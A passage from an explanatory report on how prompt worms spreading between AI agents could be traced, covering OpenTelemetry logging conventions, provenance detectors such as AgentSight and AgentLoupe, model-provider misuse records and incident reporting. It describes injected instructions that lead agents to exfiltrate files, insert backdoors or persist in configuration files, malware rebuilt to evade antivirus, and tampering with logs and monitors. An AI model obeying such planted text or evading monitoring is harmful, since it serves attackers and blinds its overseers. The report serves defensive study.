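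| It loaded the note on Tuesday | The version of the file, and the new session |
| It wrote to Ben's assistant | An identifier for the new message, and the session that sent it |
| Ben's assistant read the message and changed the calendar | The same identifier, the details of the change, and the session in which both happened |

The calendar change shares no words with either message, so a text search would not find the connection. If Ana's company had no record of the note, an investigator would see one message arrive on Monday and a different one leave on Tuesday, with nothing to connect them.

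### Tool calls and their content

Records of tool calls are the most direct evidence of what an agent did. The tool's name is rarely enough, because Ben's assistant would use the same calendar tool for any appointment. Zavrak's detectors also needed the content of the calls to do much better than guessing.

The OpenTelemetry standard has conventions for AI software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers requests to models and tools, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents as a whole. Most of the text that an investigator would need is optional:

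| Record | Status |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, such as running a tool | Required |
| Identifiers for the agent and the conversation | Required where they apply or are available |
| Name of the tool | Recommended |
| Arguments and results of a tool call | Opt-in |
| Instructions, messages to the model and its replies | Opt-in |
| Documents that the agent retrieved | Opt-in |

These conventions are unfinished. The notice that replaced OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* points to a separate repository. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, the conventions there were still labeled as in development on August 21, 2026, and the repository had no official release.

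Coding agents including VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can already export records through OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that Copilot has one setting for exporting records and another for including content. With only the first turned on, the records contain details such as model names, durations and token counts. If Ben's assistant worked the same way, his company might learn that a calendar tool had run, but not what it had changed.

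Developers also have to add this kind of logging to each agent framework separately. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work while engineers review the result.

A company can instead record tool calls at a gateway, a program that sits between its agents and their tools. Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis to use these records because an agent's prompts and reasoning are often confidential. A gateway records each tool's inputs and outputs, but it misses anything the agent does by another route. It may also miss the user's request, in which case its records would not show whether Ben had asked for the calendar change himself.

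### Memory, settings and add-ons

In the *AgentWorm* tests, the worm's text stayed in the agent's configuration file through five restarts. A record of changes to such files would show which ones were infected, even if the agent had not yet passed the infection on. To judge a change, an investigator would need the old and new text and a record of what the agent had read beforehand. For add-ons, the investigator would also need the source and version, because many agents may have installed the same package.

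OpenTelemetry's published conventions list eight standard operations, such as retrieving documents and running a tool, but none for saving to memory. A memory update may therefore be recorded as an ordinary tool call, without the contents of the update. If the software around the agent saves memories automatically, there may be no tool call to record. Host records can show that the memory file changed, but not necessarily why.

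These records would also miss a worm that spreads within a single session and saves nothing.

### Messages between agents

A log of senders, recipients and times can show a chain of agents that each receive a message and then send one. Detectors that watch groups of agents, such as Skynet and INFA-Guard, depend on this information. But ordinary delegation also produces such chains, so a defender would usually need the message text as well.

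The operator of a shared channel has every message posted there, but may not know which agents read a message and cannot see what they saved or did afterward. Agents can also reach each other by email or through shared documents, which leave records elsewhere.

OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier can group events within one conversation. The picnic example could involve three conversations, two for Ana's assistant and one for Ben's, each with its own identifier. The published fields for an agent's work can record a data source, such as a database or website, but there is no standard field for the message from another agent that led to an action.

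### Which input led to which action

Provenance is a record of which input led to which action. Without it, complete logs of the picnic would show only that Ben's assistant read the message before it changed the calendar.

Software can infer some links by comparing text. Zavrak's detector connects two tool calls if the beginning of the first call's response, or one of the first few longer words in that response, appears in the later call's arguments. This works well for text that agents copy exactly, such as file names, but it can miss a link when an agent paraphrases.

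Zha and Wang's defense avoids this problem because it labels everything an agent writes after reading outside text. But the labels only show possible influence, and most of the labeled output will have nothing to do with an attack.

Zavrak describes a more precise detector, MindGuard, which uses the model's attention patterns. These patterns reflect how strongly the model draws on different parts of its input. MindGuard detected poisoned tools with an average precision of 94% to 99%, but it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models generally do not have.

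An investigator could also rerun the agent without the suspicious message to see whether it still took the action, much as SkillSentry compares an agent's behavior with and without an add-on. This would require several runs and the full text of everything else the agent had read.

### Programs, files and connections

Agents often start other programs, and an agent's own log may not show what those programs do. The operating system can record the programs and the files and network connections they use, but not why the agent started them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is supposed to improve some code but reads a malicious web page and inserts a backdoor. The agent's log might show that a script ran successfully, and the system's log might show that a program wrote to a file, but neither would connect the file to the web page.

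Their tool, AgentSight, combines both kinds of record. It uses eBPF, a technology that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight captures the agent's exchanges with its model before encryption or after decryption, and also records what the agent's programs do. It then uses three clues to link a model's response to an action:

- The agent started the program that acted, either directly or through other programs.
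- The action came within half a second of the response.
- The action used a file name, web address or command from the response.

A second language model reads the combined record and checks it for suspicious behavior. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model recognized the attack. In another test, six agents working together produced 3,153 events even after condensing. These are single cases, so they don't provide a recall or false positive rate.

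AgentSight would have trouble with the picnic, because Ana's assistant used its note a day later and in a new session. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to each exchange with a model. When the agent writes a file, the paper's tool keeps the label with the file and passes it to any program that later opens the file.

In a test similar to the worm in *AgentWorm*, one session wrote an instruction into a file that agents load when they start, and a separate session later followed it. The tool, AgentLoupe, used the file to link the second session's action to the first. In another test, the operating system ran a program on a schedule after an agent had finished its work, and AgentLoupe traced the program back to that agent.

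Labels can spread to too many programs. If ten programs read a labeled file, and each program that receives the label writes a new file that ten others read, 1,000 programs would receive the label in the third round. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label whenever a user makes a new request and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their tool makes false links or misses real ones.

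The tools add little to the time an agent takes to finish a task:

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a collection of code | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

In the later test, Bao and colleagues ran both tools on the same machine. Each figure comes from only three or five runs, so small differences may be due to chance. In one case, compiling took slightly less time with part of AgentLoupe switched on than with no monitoring. The percentages also leave out the cost of storing the records.

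AgentLoupe's labels stay on one computer. If Ana's assistant writes to an assistant on another machine, the message arrives without its label. An investigator would still need an identifier that both companies had recorded.

### Use of a model

Records of model use can show which machines contact a model, how often, and how much text they exchange. These records could expose an AI-driven worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, which made hundreds of queries for each machine it attacked. They would be weaker evidence of a prompt worm, which might add only a few requests to an assistant's normal work.

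Malware will not log its own requests through OpenTelemetry, so a defender would have to find them in network records. Even legitimate software may record OpenAI as the provider when a request went elsewhere, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. OpenTelemetry's conventions also recommend recording the server's address, which can help identify the actual provider.

A worm that runs its own model may send no requests to an outside company, so the host would need to record unexpected use of its processor, memory or GPU. AgentLoupe detects exchanges by markers in the formats OpenAI and Anthropic use, so it may miss some local models.

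### What a model provider can see

A company that provides a model can see requests from many customers at once. Some of the best public evidence of how much this reveals comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts, which used Anthropic's chatbot, its coding agent Claude Code and its API (the interface through which other software uses the model).

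The researchers matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attack techniques. Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and 69% used it to develop malware or other capabilities. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others on the same network. Lateral movement is the closest category to a worm's spread, though a person can direct it step by step. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole group, and lateral movement was the best predictor of high risk of any technique.

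These shares cover only the attackers Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, so they do not show how many it missed. Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The ATT&CK catalog has codes for individual techniques but none for an AI that links them together and decides what to do next. The spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100. A list of those techniques would not have distinguished it from dozens of medium-risk accounts that used a similar number.

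Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes whole operations. One espionage group, which the company links to Russia, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If the products detected it, the agents rebuilt it until they no longer did. A victim's antivirus program might see each version as a new file, but Anthropic could see the requests that produced them all. It could also connect attacks on more than 20 organizations, each of which might have had records of only the attack on itself.

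Provider records can point to the wrong person, though. In another case in the report, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations, so their requests came from the victim's account.

With a prompt worm, the provider would see requests from ordinary customers whose assistants had picked up the text. If Ana's and Ben's assistants used the same provider, it might have both halves of the picnic exchange; otherwise, each provider would have only one half.

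Customers can now get some of these records directly. Anthropic began a public test in October 2026 of a feature that exports traces through OpenTelemetry, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026). The feature helps customers monitor their own agents but not anyone else's.

A provider can't monitor an open-weight model, which anyone can download, when someone runs it on their own hardware, as in the Toronto experiment. The provider also has no account to close. The remaining evidence is on the infected machines and the network between them.

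### Records in many hands

Responsibility for the records is usually divided like this:

| Record | Who usually has it | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and memory | The agent's owner, or the company that hosts the agent | What other agents did with its messages |
| Messages in a shared channel | The channel's operator | What agents saved or did after reading them |
| Programs, files and connections | The machine's owner | Activity on other machines |
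| Requests to a commercial model | The provider, and sometimes the customer | Agents that use another model |
| Use of a local model | Whoever controls the machine | Where the worm came from |

Tracing a worm across organizations requires each one to have kept the right records and to be willing to share them. If a worm passes through five organizations and each independently has a 50% chance of meeting both conditions, the chance of reconstructing the whole chain is about 3% (0.5⁵). At 90% each, it is about 59%. A partial chain would still help, since a company that learns where its infection came from can warn that organization.

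Privacy is a strong reason not to keep or share the text. A log that includes the picnic message would also include Ana's emails about salaries, and possibly passwords her assistant had used. OpenTelemetry warns that messages to and from a model are likely to contain personal information, and by default it records none of them.

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems handling a lot of data or sensitive text store the content separately and put only a reference to it in the main log. An investigator could then follow much of a chain by its identifiers and ask for access to the text only when necessary. The published conventions did not yet include a common way to record these references.

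Saving each agent conversation once takes much less storage than saving the full input of every model request. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, each with 20,000 words of text. At six bytes per word, saving each session once takes 12 gigabytes a day. But an agent typically resends the whole conversation to its model with every request, and OpenTelemetry's field for the model's input includes that history. If each session has 50 requests and the conversation grows evenly, logging that field for every request would store about 510,000 words per session, or 306 gigabytes a day.

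Many companies save space by keeping only a sample of their records. A sample is enough to measure average speed or cost, but not to follow a worm from one session to the next. If a company kept a random 10% of sessions, it would have both sessions in a linked pair only 1% of the time.

An attacker who controls a machine may be able to change its logs. The Toronto worm, for example, had administrator access that could have let it interfere with monitoring tools. According to Anthropic, some malware in the Russian operation blocked updates to the victim's security software. Sending records to a separate, protected machine as soon as possible preserves records made before the attack, but later records may be false or missing. A prompt worm usually has only the agent's permissions, so the host's records of its activity may be more reliable, provided the agent cannot edit them.

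The logs would also contain the worm's own text. AgentSight and AgentLoupe both send their records to a language model for analysis, and that model might be vulnerable to prompt injection too. Neither paper reports testing this.

### Mandatory incident reporting

Nicolas Papernot, who led the team behind the Toronto worm, wants companies to be required to report security incidents. In eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), an AFP interview, he said the public learns only what "AI developers are willing to release". He argued that academic researchers need much more information about incidents to develop countermeasures quickly. Otherwise they have to spend time working out what the threat is, and may not see what attackers are doing until an attack begins.

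Public records of AI incidents show this dependence on developers. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The entry's AI-written summary relies on Anthropic's analysis of the 832 accounts. If Anthropic had not published that analysis, the monitor would not have this entry.

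Papernot did not say in the interview what would count as an incident or who would have to report it. A rule that applied only to AI developers would miss a worm that ran on a downloaded model, as Papernot's did, so the worm's victims would need to report too. If companies had to report every suspicious alert, false alarms could overwhelm whoever received the reports, but if they had to report only confirmed attacks, the first reports might come after the worm had spread widely.

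Reports could also expose private data or give attackers useful details, so full reports might have to go to a restricted group. A duty to report would not by itself produce the evidence. If Ana's company had never recorded her assistant's note, it could report that something had happened but not how the message got from one assistant to the other.
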